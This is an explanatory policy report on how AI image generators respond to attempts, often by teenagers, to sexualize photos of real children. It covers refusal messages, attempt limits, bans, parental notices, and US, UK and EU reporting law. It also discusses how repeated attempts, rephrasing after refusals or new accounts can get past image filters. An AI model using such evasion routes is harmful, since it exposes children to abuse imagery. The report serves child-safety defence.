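Medical pictures are harder because the original may show a naked child. In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that Google had closed the account of a father who had photographed his toddler's groin for a doctor. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. Google had flagged the picture while trying to find unknown abuse images, and human review didn't correct the error. Hash matching would not have caused this mistake because the picture was new.

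An image generator has little need to edit a photo of a naked child, even for a parent. It can refuse while a chatbot explains how to contact a doctor. For a textbook or leaflet, it can draw a plain anatomical diagram that shows no real child. Refusing these edits is defensible, but the company shouldn't assume that a parent who uploads a photo of a rash is an abuser.

As with age prediction, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when the thing being detected is rare. Suppose users make a million edits to photos of children in a month, and 200 of these are attempts to sexualize a child. If the check catches 98% of the attempts and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the other edits, it stops 196 attempts and about 5,000 harmless edits. These numbers are invented, but with similar ones, more than nine in ten blocks would affect users who had done nothing wrong.

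That trade-off may be acceptable for a block, since 5,000 people lose one edit and 196 sexualized images of children never appear. But a single block is far too weak a basis for suspending an account. The company can also reduce wrongful blocks by testing its filters on harmless requests involving swim meets, school plays and family holidays, as well as on attempts at abuse. OpenAI's published results for Images 2.5 come only from prompts meant to produce prohibited pictures, so they don't show how many coaches and parents the system blocks.

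## What to do after refusing

A boy uploads a classmate's photo, asks an image generator to undress her and gets a refusal. No fake exists yet, but he still has the photo and may still want the fake. The company can stop at the refusal or take further steps that affect his account and perhaps his family.

The table lists eight responses, from mildest to most severe. A company can combine them, but whichever it chooses, it has to make a report where the law requires one.

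| Response | Purpose | Risk to the user | Risk to the child in the photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | Stops this picture | He doesn't learn what was wrong | He tries again, here or elsewhere |
| Refusal that explains the harm and the law | Corrects false beliefs about fakes | An innocent user feels accused | Too much detail helps him rephrase |
| Pointer to help | Gives him someone to talk to | A bad experience puts him off asking again | It doesn't stop him |
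| Pause on image tools | Interrupts a run of attempts | He loses a tool he uses for schoolwork | He uses another tool in the meantime |
| Human review | Corrects software errors and finds patterns | A stranger reads his messages | A stranger sees her photo |
| Notice to a linked parent | Brings in an adult who can act at home | The parent overreacts or is violent | The parent hides the evidence |
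| Suspension | Cuts off a user who persists | He loses the whole service for a time | He opens a new account |
| Permanent ban | Ends misuse of the account | One mistake costs him the service for good | He moves to a nudify app, out of the company's sight |

Researchers have evaluated warnings and pointers to help, though in a different setting. The case for the other steps rests mostly on reasoning and a few incidents.

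### What OpenAI does

OpenAI's policy starts at the severe end of this list. OpenAI says it bans any user who tries to generate or upload CSAM and reports them to NCMEC. The rule also covers "child sexual exploitation material", which OpenAI doesn't define. The policy, dated September 2025, doesn't describe a separate process for minors or a way to appeal. Read literally, it treats a 14-year-old's first attempt the same as an attempt by an adult who has a collection of abuse images. OpenAI hasn't explained how strictly it applies the rule to children, or whether a suggestive but legal edit would trigger it.

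When the attempt comes through another company's app, OpenAI notifies the developer and gives them a chance to ban the user. OpenAI bans developers who let a pattern of abuse continue. Its staff also look for banned users who return with new accounts.

OpenAI advises outside developers to respond more gradually than it does itself. Its *Build with child safety in mind* suggests warning messages, human review, rate limits and "friction" for repeated misuse, as well as bans.

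The company also responds more gradually to violence. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may end a conversation that raises a serious concern about harm to others, or temporarily suspend a teenager's account. OpenAI can also close the account permanently. A parent whose account is linked to the teenager's may receive a notice in each case, although OpenAI is still introducing some of these notices. Parents may also receive notices about serious signs of self-harm or disordered eating.

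Sexual images of peers are not on that list. A father might therefore learn that OpenAI suspended his son for threatening a girl. But if OpenAI bans his son for trying to make a sexual image of her, the father has no reason to expect a notice and might first hear of it from the police.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) offers some guidance on the tone to use with teenagers. It makes four commitments about users aged 13 to 17: to put their safety first, encourage support offline, avoid both condescending to them and treating them as adults, and set clear expectations. These describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, not how they have performed in tests.

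"Teen safety first" is hard to apply when one teenager is a danger to another. OpenAI promised extra care in areas such as self-harm, sexual roleplay and body image, which mostly concern harm to the user. When it described an updated version in August 2026, it emphasized rules against romantic language and emotional dependence. If a boy wants to hurt a classmate, the rules need to protect her as well as him.

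Other companies also punish users severely. SpaceX, for example, has sued Grok users. A father lost his Google account over a photo meant for a doctor, which shows why banned users need to be able to appeal to a person who can consider the context and reverse the decision.

### Do warnings stop people?

Some of the most useful data on warnings comes from Pornhub in the United Kingdom. In February 2021, the site began warning anyone who typed a search term associated with CSAM that such material is illegal, and directing them to Stop It Now, an anonymous service for people worried about their own sexual interest in children. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity, runs the service. In March 2022, the site added a chatbot that gave prewritten answers and offered the same help.

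*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 2.2 million sessions triggered at least one warning over one year, and almost 82% of those triggered only one. In 5,637 sessions, fewer than 0.3% of the total, users kept searching for CSAM despite many warnings.

The share of all searches that triggered a warning fell from 0.101% in July 2021, before the chatbot, to 0.080% in July 2022. It was 0.088% in July 2023, when the site had switched the chatbot off for a month. This pattern is consistent with the chatbot preventing some searches. But the site had also reworded the warning shortly before, and when the chatbot returned in August, the share did not differ significantly from its level before the chatbot existed. The August sample was small, so this doesn't prove the chatbot had no effect.

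Scanlan and colleagues call this a clear deterrent effect, but the study can't establish how large it was. They had no data from before the first warning and no group of users who searched without seeing one. They also counted browser sessions instead of people, so someone who searched in several private windows could appear as several people who each stopped after one warning. Some search terms were ambiguous too, so some users may have stopped because they were never looking for CSAM.

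Few people sought help through the chatbot. It appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information, or about one for every 1,700 appearances. The charity identified 46 people who contacted its helpline after using the chatbot. Still, adding a link costs a company almost nothing, and these people may not have sought help otherwise.

Requests for information fell during the project, perhaps because the same people kept seeing the same message. *reThink Chatbot*, a set of slides on the evaluation, recommends using such messages in more places and changing the warning page to keep people's attention. It also recommends a chatbot that can handle a wider range of questions, since some typed conversations had gone badly.

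### Why teenagers may react differently

The people who saw these warnings were looking for existing pictures, usually of strangers, on a site meant for adults. Those looking for CSAM generally stayed on the site after the warning and watched legal videos instead, but a boy who wants a nude picture of one particular girl has no legal substitute.

A threat of prosecution may mean little to a 14-year-old who doesn't believe the police would charge someone his age. His friends may also be watching, and he might screenshot the warning for them as a joke.

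A warning could also work better on teenagers than on adults, because it may tell them something they didn't know. An adult who searches for CSAM probably knows that it's illegal, but some young people in Thorn's survey thought that a minor could legally make a deepfake nude.

A company could test this by randomly varying the message it shows users whose requests it has refused, then comparing how many try again. Nobody in the test would get a picture. But the company would not see who had left for a nudify app, so it might assume that users who switched tools had given up. Scanlan and colleagues had the same problem, because they couldn't tell whether people who stopped searching on Pornhub went to other sites.

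### What the refusal should tell him

For an obvious attempt to undress someone, the message could be:

> I can't make this picture because it would turn a photo of a real person into a sexual image. That can hurt them badly, even if it's fake and you never share it. If they're under 18, making it can be a serious crime, even if you're under 18 too. If you already have pictures like this, don't send them to anyone, and talk to an adult you trust. If you keep asking for this, we'll limit your account.

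The message addresses the two beliefs from Thorn's survey, that a fake does no harm and that harm begins only when someone shares it. It uses "can be" when describing the crime because laws differ and the software may have misjudged the photo.

The refusal message doesn't identify the word or detail that triggered the refusal, because the user could use that to rephrase his request. It also doesn't promise to keep the attempt private, since the company may have to report it. If he already has pictures, the message tells him to talk to an adult. It doesn't tell him to delete them, because the police may need them as evidence, and advising him to keep them would be no better.

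If the refusal links to a helpline, it should be one that works with teenagers. A service for adults who are attracted to children would confuse most 14-year-olds who want a sexualized image of a classmate. It could also convince a boy that he is a pedophile when he is attracted to someone his own age and has tried to do something cruel.

### Why repeated attempts matter

In OpenAI's September 2026 test of ChatGPT Images 2.5, the main model showed the user an unsafe picture in response to 0.52% of adversarial sexual prompts, or about one in 190. Someone who tries repeatedly is more likely to get an unsafe picture.

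Suppose each of a boy's attempts has an independent 0.52% chance of getting through. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.9948^20, or about 0.90, so he has about a 10% chance of getting at least one picture. The table also shows the result at 2.07%, the rate for the older Images 2.0.

| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one picture at 0.52% | At 2.07% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.1% |
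| 3 | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| 20 | 9.9% | 34% |
| 50 | 23% | 65% |

Real attempts aren't independent. His true chance is lower than the table suggests if the filter reliably recognizes the request, since sending it 20 times won't help him, and higher if he learns something from each refusal. The 0.52% is also uncertain, because it probably comes from a single unsafe picture. A true failure rate of nearly 3% could have produced that result by chance, and at that rate at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 44% of the time.

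The company can make each check more accurate, but it also needs to limit the number of attempts per account. If it pauses his image tools after three attempts, his chance of success in this example falls from about 10% to 1.6%.

A user's attempts are harder to count when he uses an app another firm built on OpenAI's models, because many people's requests may arrive under that firm's account. OpenAI asks developers to label each request with a "safety identifier", a code that stays the same for each user but doesn't reveal their name or email address. OpenAI can then link the attempts to one user and limit him without cutting off everyone else on the app.

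Innocent users will sometimes reach the same count. The hypothetical check from the previous section wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless edits to photos of children, so a user who makes ten such edits has about a 5% chance of at least one wrongful block. If the errors are independent, the chance of three or more is about 1 in 70,000, so three blocks in ten edits look like strong evidence of abuse.

Filters tend to repeat their mistakes, so if one wrongly blocks a swim coach's first team photo, it will probably block the next nine too. Three blocks are enough to justify a short pause, since the coach can wait a day for his pictures, but a person should review his requests before the company imposes a harsher penalty. The company should also give more weight to a plain request for a nude than to a borderline edit.

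I know of no trial that settles how long the pause should last. The Lancaster boys got around their app's "cooling off" period, but that app was limiting how fast they could make sexual pictures, not responding to an attempt it had blocked. A pause works only if the user can't escape it by opening another account. OpenAI suggests that developers use email addresses and device IDs to find people who do this. During the pause, the user should still be able to use the chatbot for homework or to ask for help.

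### Human review and notices to parents

A reviewer can notice things that a count of refusals doesn't show. Three refused requests might come from a coach, a boy going through photos of his classmates, or a girl trying to find out how someone made a fake of her. OpenAI says its experts examine material only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse, which limits how much private content they see. Reviewers need the authority to clear a user.

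Human review matters more before the company notifies a parent. A parent may beat the child or throw him out, and if the software was wrong, the company will have falsely told a family that their son tried to make sexual images of a child. The company should notify a parent only when a reviewer has confirmed the attempt and the teenager's account is already linked to the parent's.

OpenAI's existing notices include a brief description of the concern and sometimes advice, but no transcript. A notice about a sexualized image could follow the same format. It should leave out the girl's name and photo, so that the boy's parents don't contact her before anyone has asked what she wants.

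The case for notifying parents is that they can do things the company can't, such as ask about other apps, check what their child has already made and contact the school. OpenAI also lets parents turn off image generation in a linked account. A notice might have told the Radnor freshman's parents why he had bought the app, although the app's maker had no reason to send one.

Parental notices offer limited protection because linking accounts is voluntary and either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time, though OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does. OpenAI publishes no results on whether its notices change what teenagers do. Even so, a company that already notifies parents about serious threats of violence has little reason not to notify them about confirmed attempts to make a sexual image of a classmate.

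### Ban him or give him another chance?

Britain is moving toward uniform bans. On November 16, 2026, the regulator Ofcom decided in its *Statement* (2026) that certain services should ban users who generate, share or upload child sexual exploitation and abuse content. The measure still has to pass through Parliament. The minister for online safety promised in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026) that "vile predators" who share such material would be "thrown off and kept off". Neither announcement explains what should happen when the offender is a child.

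Ofcom's wording can be read to exclude a boy whose request the company has blocked, because he has not generated a picture and the yearbook portrait he uploaded is not abuse material. OpenAI's policy includes him because it also covers attempts.

There is a serious case for banning everyone who tries to make these images. Giving the boy a second chance puts the girl at risk again, without her knowledge. A uniform rule is also easy to explain, and nobody can avoid it by pretending to be 15. If the Lancaster families are right about the months after the first tip, leniency has already left girls unprotected in at least one school.

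*Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that states should put behavioral interventions ahead of punishment when students make sexualized AI images of other students. The brief addresses lawmakers and schools, and a school can talk to the student, involve his parents and check on him later. An AI company can do much less, so the argument only partly applies to it.

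A ban may also send the boy to a nudify app that would make the image. But a refusal already gives him a reason to switch, even if he keeps his account. We don't know how many more teenagers would leave if they were also banned.

In the example with a 0.52% failure rate, a ban after one attempt would give him a 0.5% chance of getting a picture, compared with 1.6% if a pause came after three. The ban is safer, but any firm limit would provide most of the improvement over allowing 20 attempts without penalty. The case for an immediate ban is stronger when the filters are less reliable. At a 3% failure rate, three attempts would give him almost a 9% chance.

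I think a company that blocks a likely minor's first attempt should record it and pause his access, then ban him if he persists. A company with weak filters should make the pause long and impose it after the first attempt. A user should lose this second chance if he has already made or shared sexual images of a child, tries to get around the pause or uploads known CSAM. A company can reasonably ban adults at once if they plainly try to sexualize a real child.

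A user shouldn't get lighter treatment just because he says he is young. A reviewer can consider the age prediction, a parent's linked account and the conversation together. If the company gives him a second chance, it should still try to help the girl he targeted. It usually can't warn her because it doesn't know who she is, but it can tell his parents or make a report.

### Five requests

A boy who is probably 15 uploads a classmate's photo and asks for a nude of her. The company blocks the request, shows him the explanation and pauses his image tools. Because his intent is clear, a person should review this attempt without waiting for two more. The reviewer looks for signs that he has already made other pictures. If he has a linked parent, the company notifies them once it has confirmed the attempt. If he says that he has pictures and is about to share them, the company should treat the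 case as urgent and not wait for him to come back. OpenAI's published policy calls for reporting and banning him at this point.

**A suggestive edit of a classmate.** If another boy asks the generator to put a classmate in a bikini, the company should block this too, but it shouldn't tell him that he has tried to commit a crime, because the picture would often be legal. A shorter message can say, "I don't make this kind of change to pictures of people who may be under 18." The company should treat one such request as less serious than a request for a nude, since he may want a picture for a swim-team poster. If he adds that he wants everyone at school to laugh at her, or asks for the same edit of four other girls, the company should pause his access to the tools and have someone review the requests.

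If a 16-year-old girl uploads a selfie and asks for a nude version, the refusal message should not accuse her of hurting anyone. It can tell her that nobody has a right to such a picture, and that if someone is pressing or threatening her, she can get help without sending anything. A chatbot can then ask whether she's all right. An automatic report and ban, or an automatic notice to her parents, could frighten her into silence just when a blackmailer is demanding a picture, so a reviewer should consider her safety first.

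The company should keep the block and a record of the request, whatever the user says. A user who claims a selfie is her own may have uploaded a photo of someone else, and the claim is no longer credible if the same user uploads selfies of three different girls.

Suppose a girl writes that a boy at school has made a fake nude of her and that she's scared. A crude filter might block her message because it contains her age and the word "nude", which would be one of the worst mistakes here. The chatbot should tell her that it isn't her fault, encourage her to tell an adult she trusts and explain how to use Take It Down. Children in the UK can use a similar service called Report Remove. OpenAI tells developers to direct young victims to these services. If a child is in immediate danger, it advises developers to refer the case to emergency services and tell the child how to contact emergency services.

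The chatbot should also ask her not to upload the picture, because she doesn't need to show it to get advice. If she has already uploaded it, perhaps to ask whether it looks real, the upload could be flagged just as an offender's would be, and OpenAI says it immediately bans accounts associated with CSAM, including those that upload it. A reviewer should read her message before the company takes action against her account. Any report should make clear that she appears to be the victim, or the police may start by investigating her.

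If a 14-year-old asks whether it's normal for one breast to be larger than the other, the chatbot should answer. If they want a labeled diagram for biology homework, the generator can draw a plain medical one that shows no real person. The company shouldn't count either request toward a limit. If it treats ordinary curiosity about bodies as misconduct, teenagers will learn to take their questions to pornography sites.

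A boy who asks whether it's illegal to make a fake nude of someone may be planning to make one, or he may have just received one from a friend and be wondering what to do. Either way, he should get a clear answer: making one can be a crime even if he's a minor, and he shouldn't make one or pass one on.

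## When a provider must report, and what follows for the young person

A company can decide whether to warn, suspend or ban a boy who tries to make a nude image from a classmate's photo, but US law requires it to report some cases to the authorities and lets it choose whether to report others. Congress wrote most of these rules before image generators were widely available.

### What triggers a report in the United States

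The duty to report is in section 2258A of title 18, the federal criminal code, and much of its current wording comes from the *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018*. A provider must report to the CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible" once it has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to a CSAM offense under any of six federal laws. If the facts indicate only that such an offense "may be planned or imminent", the provider may report but doesn't have to.

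The U.S. *REPORT Act* (2024) extended providers' duty to report to child sex trafficking and enticement (persuading or coercing a minor into illegal sexual activity). Enticement could include a boy's threat to share a fake nude of a girl unless she sends him a real one.

A "provider" is a company that offers electronic communication or remote computing, such as storing or processing files, to the public. A company that hosts an image generator processes users' photos on its servers, so it seems to qualify, and several AI companies already file reports. The developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know what a user tried to make, so it has nothing to report.

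The law does not require a provider to "search, screen, or scan for" offenses, so a company may have thousands of reports to file or none, depending on how much it checks. Congress has a constitutional reason to accept this, because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not searches that a private company chooses to make. If the government forced companies to search, a defendant could argue that the company had acted as a government agent without a warrant, and a court might exclude the evidence. Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (2025) argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has already put prosecutions over child sexual abuse material (CSAM) at risk through a settlement with a large platform over its failure to block such material.

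A provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or $600,000 if it has fewer. For later failures, the limits rise to $1 million and $850,000, respectively. The largest AI companies could easily afford these fines.

The REPORT Act also requires providers to preserve the contents of a report for a year instead of 90 days. Under the old rule, a company that reported the Lancaster boys at the time of the first tip could have deleted the evidence before the police investigation began about six months later.

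### Which fakes count as CSAM

The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* defines child pornography under federal law. The definition includes a picture that someone has "created, adapted, or modified" so that an "identifiable minor" appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A classmate is identifiable if people can recognize her as a real person by her face or another feature, such as a birthmark, and prosecutors don't have to prove who she is.

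Even a crude fake can count, because the definition requires realism when the child is invented but not when viewers can recognize a real person. That person must have been under 18 either when someone made the fake or in the photo used to make it, so a sexual edit of an old yearbook portrait can qualify.

It is harder to decide whether the picture shows "sexually explicit conduct", which means real or simulated sex acts, masturbation and similar conduct, or the "lascivious exhibition of the anus, genitals, or pubic area". Nudity alone does not qualify. To decide whether a picture is lascivious, many courts use six factors from *United States v. Dost* (1986), including whether the picture focuses on the genitals, whether the pose is sexual and whether the maker meant to arouse the viewer. These factors may conflict if a nudify app keeps a girl's stiff yearbook pose. A fake that shows only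 bare breasts probably falls outside the federal definition, and a picture in a bikini usually does too.

State law may still apply. Pennsylvania prosecutors, for example, treat morphed images that show nudity as covered by state law. But the federal reporting duty covers only federal offenses, so a company may not have to report a picture even if a state could prosecute the boy for it.

Companies can't resolve such questions for every picture. Federal law protects them from most lawsuits over the reports they file and fines them for willfully failing to report, so they are safest reporting doubtful pictures. The police then have to sort through the reports, and a user who did nothing illegal may face an investigation.

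### One attempt with four possible outcomes

The table shows how the reporting duty would apply at each point in a case where a boy wants a nude image of a classmate, the image would clearly meet the federal definition, and an employee has read the record of what he did.

| What happened | Is a report required? | Does it matter that he is a minor? |
|---|---|---|
| He asked in words alone, and the generator refused | Permitted, but unsettled whether required | Only to the company's choice, if it has one |
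| He uploaded a clothed photo with a sexual instruction, and the generator refused | Permitted, with a stronger argument that it is required | Only to the company's choice, if it has one |
| The model made the picture, and a check blocked it | Probably required | No |
| He received the picture | Required | No |

A refused request produces no illegal picture, but it can show that the user is planning to make one, which is enough for a voluntary report. Whether the company must report depends on whether the request was itself a criminal attempt. Federal law punishes attempts to commit many CSAM offenses, and an attempt generally requires intent and a substantial step toward the crime. A prosecutor could argue that sending the request was a substantial step, because the user had nothing left to do but wait for the picture. A defense lawyer could reply that one typed sentence is weak proof of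 intent, since he might have been joking or testing the filter. The reporting statute doesn't settle whether such a request counts as an attempt.

An uploaded photo strengthens the case against him because it shows that he had a real girl in mind and took the trouble to find a picture of her.

When an output check blocks a finished picture, the boy never sees it, but the company now has an image on its servers that meets the definition of CSAM, so it would be hard to argue that he only planned to make one. If he receives the picture, he possesses CSAM and can share it, which makes the report more urgent.

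A provider's duty to report is less clear if only software has examined the record. The statute doesn't define "actual knowledge", and a company might argue that a classifier's score doesn't count. An employee who opens the record removes that doubt, so a badly run company has a reason not to have anyone review it.

The duty to report applies whatever the user's age. It would apply even if the user were a 15-year-old girl who got a sexually explicit fake of herself. Age matters when reporting is optional. If a likely minor makes a single text-only request that is refused, and nothing suggests he has other pictures, the company could reasonably keep a record and not report. If he uploads a classmate's photo with an explicit request, a reviewer should look at it, and the company should report him if he persists, threatens her or says he already has such images. Because the law is unsettled,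 a cautious company may report every such upload, as OpenAI's stated policy already requires.

If he asked for a bikini picture, the company would normally have no duty to report. The permission for voluntary reports probably doesn't apply either, because it covers only planned CSAM offenses.

### What the Take It Down Act adds

Publishing a fake nude of a real minor online can be a separate federal crime under the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). A reasonable person must be unable to tell the fake from an authentic picture, and the person who publishes it must intend to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse someone. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or 30 months for threatening to publish such a fake.

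The crime doesn't cover pictures that already count as child pornography, for which other federal laws carry heavier penalties. It is most useful for fakes that show a girl naked or topless without meeting the "lascivious" test. It doesn't cover fakes of someone in swimwear, and it doesn't punish making a picture, so a boy who only keeps a fake on his phone hasn't committed this offense. Congress didn't define "publish", so there is some doubt about whether sending a fake to one friend counts.

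Since May 19, 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove intimate pictures within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for her, such as a parent. The request must be signed, identify the picture and its location, and state that she didn't consent. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The person shown may need to send a new request if another student posts a cropped version.

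The duty applies to services open to the public that mainly host what users post, and to those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. It excludes email and internet access providers. An image generator that shows each picture only to the user who asked for it is probably not a service of the first type, but one with a public gallery might be. Grok's public replies appeared on X, which the FTC treats as subject to the law. According to the FTC's guidance for businesses, messaging services can also be covered, and a victim doesn't need an account to request removal.

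Even for a girl who knows about the picture, 48 hours is a long time at school. If she sends her request on Monday morning, the platform can take until Wednesday morning.

When enforcement began, the FTC opened a complaint website and reminded 15 companies, including Apple, Discord, Meta, Snapchat and X, of their duties (FTC, 2026). It then wrote to 12 nudify services that appeared to have no removal process and warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). The FTC said only that it has "reason to believe" the services fall under the Act, which doesn't settle whether they do. In September it asked victims to report platforms that miss the deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

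Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that the first person sentenced under the Act's criminal part received 15 years for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against many victims. The Act allows at most three years for a single offense, so his sentence is a poor guide to what a student might face for publishing one fake.

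NCMEC's Take It Down service has the same name, but it is a voluntary scheme for sharing hashes with platforms. A girl can submit a hash before anyone posts the picture and without knowing where it is, but no law requires platforms to use the list. She also needs a copy of the picture to create the hash, so the service is little help if she has only heard about the picture from classmates. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 submissions covering over 273,000 images and videos, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

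A girl who knows where a picture is posted can use both the Act and the hash. The Act sets a deadline for that platform to remove the picture, and the hash may stop copies elsewhere.

### Reporting in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 contains a duty to report child sexual exploitation and abuse content to the National Crime Agency. The duty applies to search engines and to services where users can encounter each other's content. A company that already reports the material to a foreign body such as NCMEC doesn't have to report it twice. Unlike US law, the Act requires companies to take steps against illegal content before they know of a particular picture. Ofcom's codes call on some services to match uploads against hash lists.

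British criminal law also covers more pictures than American law does. It prohibits "indecent" photographs and pseudo-photographs of anyone under 18, and a nude can be indecent without meeting the American test for lasciviousness. But the British reporting duty depends on detected content, so it doesn't clearly cover a refused request that produced no picture. The duty also may not apply to a generator that shows its pictures only to the person who asked, because such a generator may not be a user-to-user service.

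Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' content must tell the police or courts when it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The rule isn't specific to CSAM. Sexual abuse of a child clearly threatens the child's safety, but companies and lawyers could disagree about whether a classmate's failed attempt to make a fake does. The Act also forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor users. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate regulation that would require companies to report CSAM to a new EU center.

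A company with users in all three places therefore can't use a single legal test, but it can keep the same internal record everywhere, because each authority will want to know what the user asked for, whether a picture exists and who may have it.

### What NCMEC received in 2025

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and NCMEC linked about 1.5 million of them to generative AI. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the AI-related reports.

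| Type of AI-related report | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services' reports, with no actionable information | 1,100,000 |
| Users altering CSAM files with AI tools, without prompts | 145,000 |
| Too little information to tell how the user had used AI | 133,000 |
| Users trying to make CSAM with an uploaded image and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| CSAM in training data, not counting Amazon's reports | 12,000 |
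| Users making or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other exploitation involving AI, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

These rounded numbers add up to about 1.43 million, so they don't cover every report. Almost three quarters of the AI-related total came from Amazon, which found possible CSAM while searching AI training datasets. Those reports didn't identify an offender the police could investigate or a victim they could help. The 1.5 million is therefore a very poor measure of how many people use image generators to abuse children.

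A boy who uploads a classmate's photo and asks for a nude would most likely be counted among the 30,000 attempts with an image and a prompt. That group probably also includes adults and people who uploaded existing CSAM. A boy who uses a nudify app that files no reports won't appear in the table. NCMEC says it is tracking cases in which classmates use such apps, but it doesn't say how many.

More than one in ten company reports lacked enough information to show where the offense occurred. Federal police can still see such a report, but NCMEC can't send it to the department near the boy's school. NCMEC named 12 companies that each filed at least 100 reports and had this problem in more than half of them. They included Amazon AI Services, the chatbot company Character Technologies, the image-tool company Invoke AI, and xAI. NCMEC saw significant improvement from Amazon and xAI in early 2026.

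NCMEC also distinguishes "referrals", which usually contain enough for police to act, from "informational" reports, which lack detail or concern pictures that many people have already reported. It counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. These add up to more than the number of reports it received, so we can't use them to calculate what share was useful.

About 1.9 million reports each pointed to a US state, and police in those states can't investigate all of them at the same speed. NCMEC flagged about 53,000 reports worldwide as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. A company that knows a boy is about to send a fake to his whole class should say so at the top of its report.

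### What a useful report contains

US law lets a company decide most of what goes in its report. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a set of policy proposals, recommends including details that identify the user and, where possible, the victim. The report should also include the picture and prompt, the location, and a timeline that covers repeated attempts. Under the proposals, the company would group files from one incident and state whether it knows or only suspects that AI made a picture. OpenAI also wants a person to review cases that software has flagged before the company reports them.

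Labeling AI images matters because the police might otherwise search for a child in immediate danger of further abuse when the picture is fake. Mistaking a real photograph for a fake is worse, because the police might ignore real abuse. Stanford's interviews found that mainstream platforms report the CSAM they discover but don't systematically try to determine whether AI made it, so NCMEC and the police have to do that.

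OpenAI's list doesn't include signs that the suspected offender is a minor. Detectives may plan a very different visit if they expect a ninth-grader rather than a 40-year-old predator. The report should include the age the user gave, any age prediction, any linked parent account and any relevant remarks about school. It should also distinguish facts from estimates, because the user may be a man who pretended to be 14.

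For example, a company might report that a user gave his age as 14 and that its software also classified him as a minor. He uploaded one clothed photo of a girl he called a classmate and asked twice for a nude. The system blocked both requests before making a picture, and he didn't mention already having one. From this report, an officer can see that the girl may need protection, but that the company has no evidence that a fake is circulating.

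If the generator made a picture, the company should report whether the user received, saved or shared it through the service. The company should also include the original clothed photo if it still has a copy, because that may be the best way to find the girl.

A girl can also report the picture herself. The REPORT Act protects a child shown in CSAM from lawsuits and criminal charges over sending a copy to the CyberTipline, unless she has engaged in misconduct. It also covers her parents and others who represent her, including teachers whom the law requires to report abuse. The Act doesn't cover sending the picture to friends as a warning. In 2025, NCMEC received more than 5,700 reports directly from victims, over twice as many as in 2024.

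### From a report to the school and the court

NCMEC reviews a company's report, tries to locate the user and makes the report available to the police. In the United States, the report often goes to one of the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which bring together federal, state and local investigators. Investigators may need a court order or subpoena to identify the account holder, and a warrant to search that person's phone. The account may belong to a parent, so the first person the police identify may not be the one who asked for the image.

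An investigation can find pictures the company never saw. If a boy made one fake with a hosted generator and 40 with a nudify app, the company's report may be the only reason anyone examines his phone. But if he made a single request and got no image, a search will expose his private messages to the police and may leave his family afraid that he'll be prosecuted.

The CyberTipline sends reports to the police, not to schools. A school may hear about the case from detectives, a parent or, as in Lancaster, a student tip that arrives long before the police become involved. The school can separate the boy from the girl in class and find her a counselor during the months a criminal case takes.

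Stanford HAI's policy brief says schools are poorly prepared for students who make sexualized images of their peers. Most states require school staff to report suspected sexual abuse, which includes using a child to produce CSAM. But a girl doesn't take part in making a fake from her photo, so teachers may not know whether the law applies. The brief says some schools act slowly on tips or focus on punishing the boy instead of supporting the victim. Some interviewees suspected that schools also wanted to hide the problem.

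The brief recommends that states specify whether school staff must report these images. It also suggests defining the behavior as cyberbullying, because nearly every state requires schools to have a bullying policy. A proposed Texas law would have done this and let schools discipline students who released or threatened to release such images. A school that already has a policy doesn't have to work out its powers during an incident.

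If prosecutors charge a minor, the case usually goes to a state juvenile court. The judge decides whether the minor committed a delinquent act and can order measures such as counseling or, as in Lancaster, probation and restitution. According to the brief, criminal charges against students who make these images appear rare in the United States.

### Prosecution or counseling

The brief recommends behavioral intervention over punishment, partly because teenagers may not understand the consequences of what they do, and because their motives range from a bad joke to large-scale abuse or blackmail. It adds that the United States already locks up young people at higher rates than other countries. A few states now require counseling or education for young or first-time offenders.

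Some of the 52 people Stanford interviewed rejected the idea that these are just "kids making bad decisions" and wanted prosecution. One legislator or legislative aide supported criminal punishment because of what they called the adult nature of the crime. Another saw the behavior as cyberbullying. Lawmakers often acted after parents told them what had happened to their daughters, or after prosecutors found they couldn't bring charges. Some admitted they hadn't really thought about child offenders when they wrote their bills.

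The interviewees included only two people who had been depicted in such images when they were children, and one parent of a victim. The study therefore can't show what victims in general want. It also recorded opinions and didn't track whether boys offended again.

Victims have good reasons to want a court involved. Police can search for copies that a school can't reach, and a judge can order the boy to pay for counseling and enforce conditions he might otherwise ignore. The Lancaster girls were also able to tell the court what the boys had done to them. If a school dismisses the first complaint, an informal talk with the boy may look like another attempt to protect him.

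Prosecution is also hard on victims. The Lancaster girls had to identify themselves in pornographic pictures for detectives, and a case can make a girl keep dealing with the images for years. She may want the pictures gone and the boy out of her classroom more than she wants a trial.

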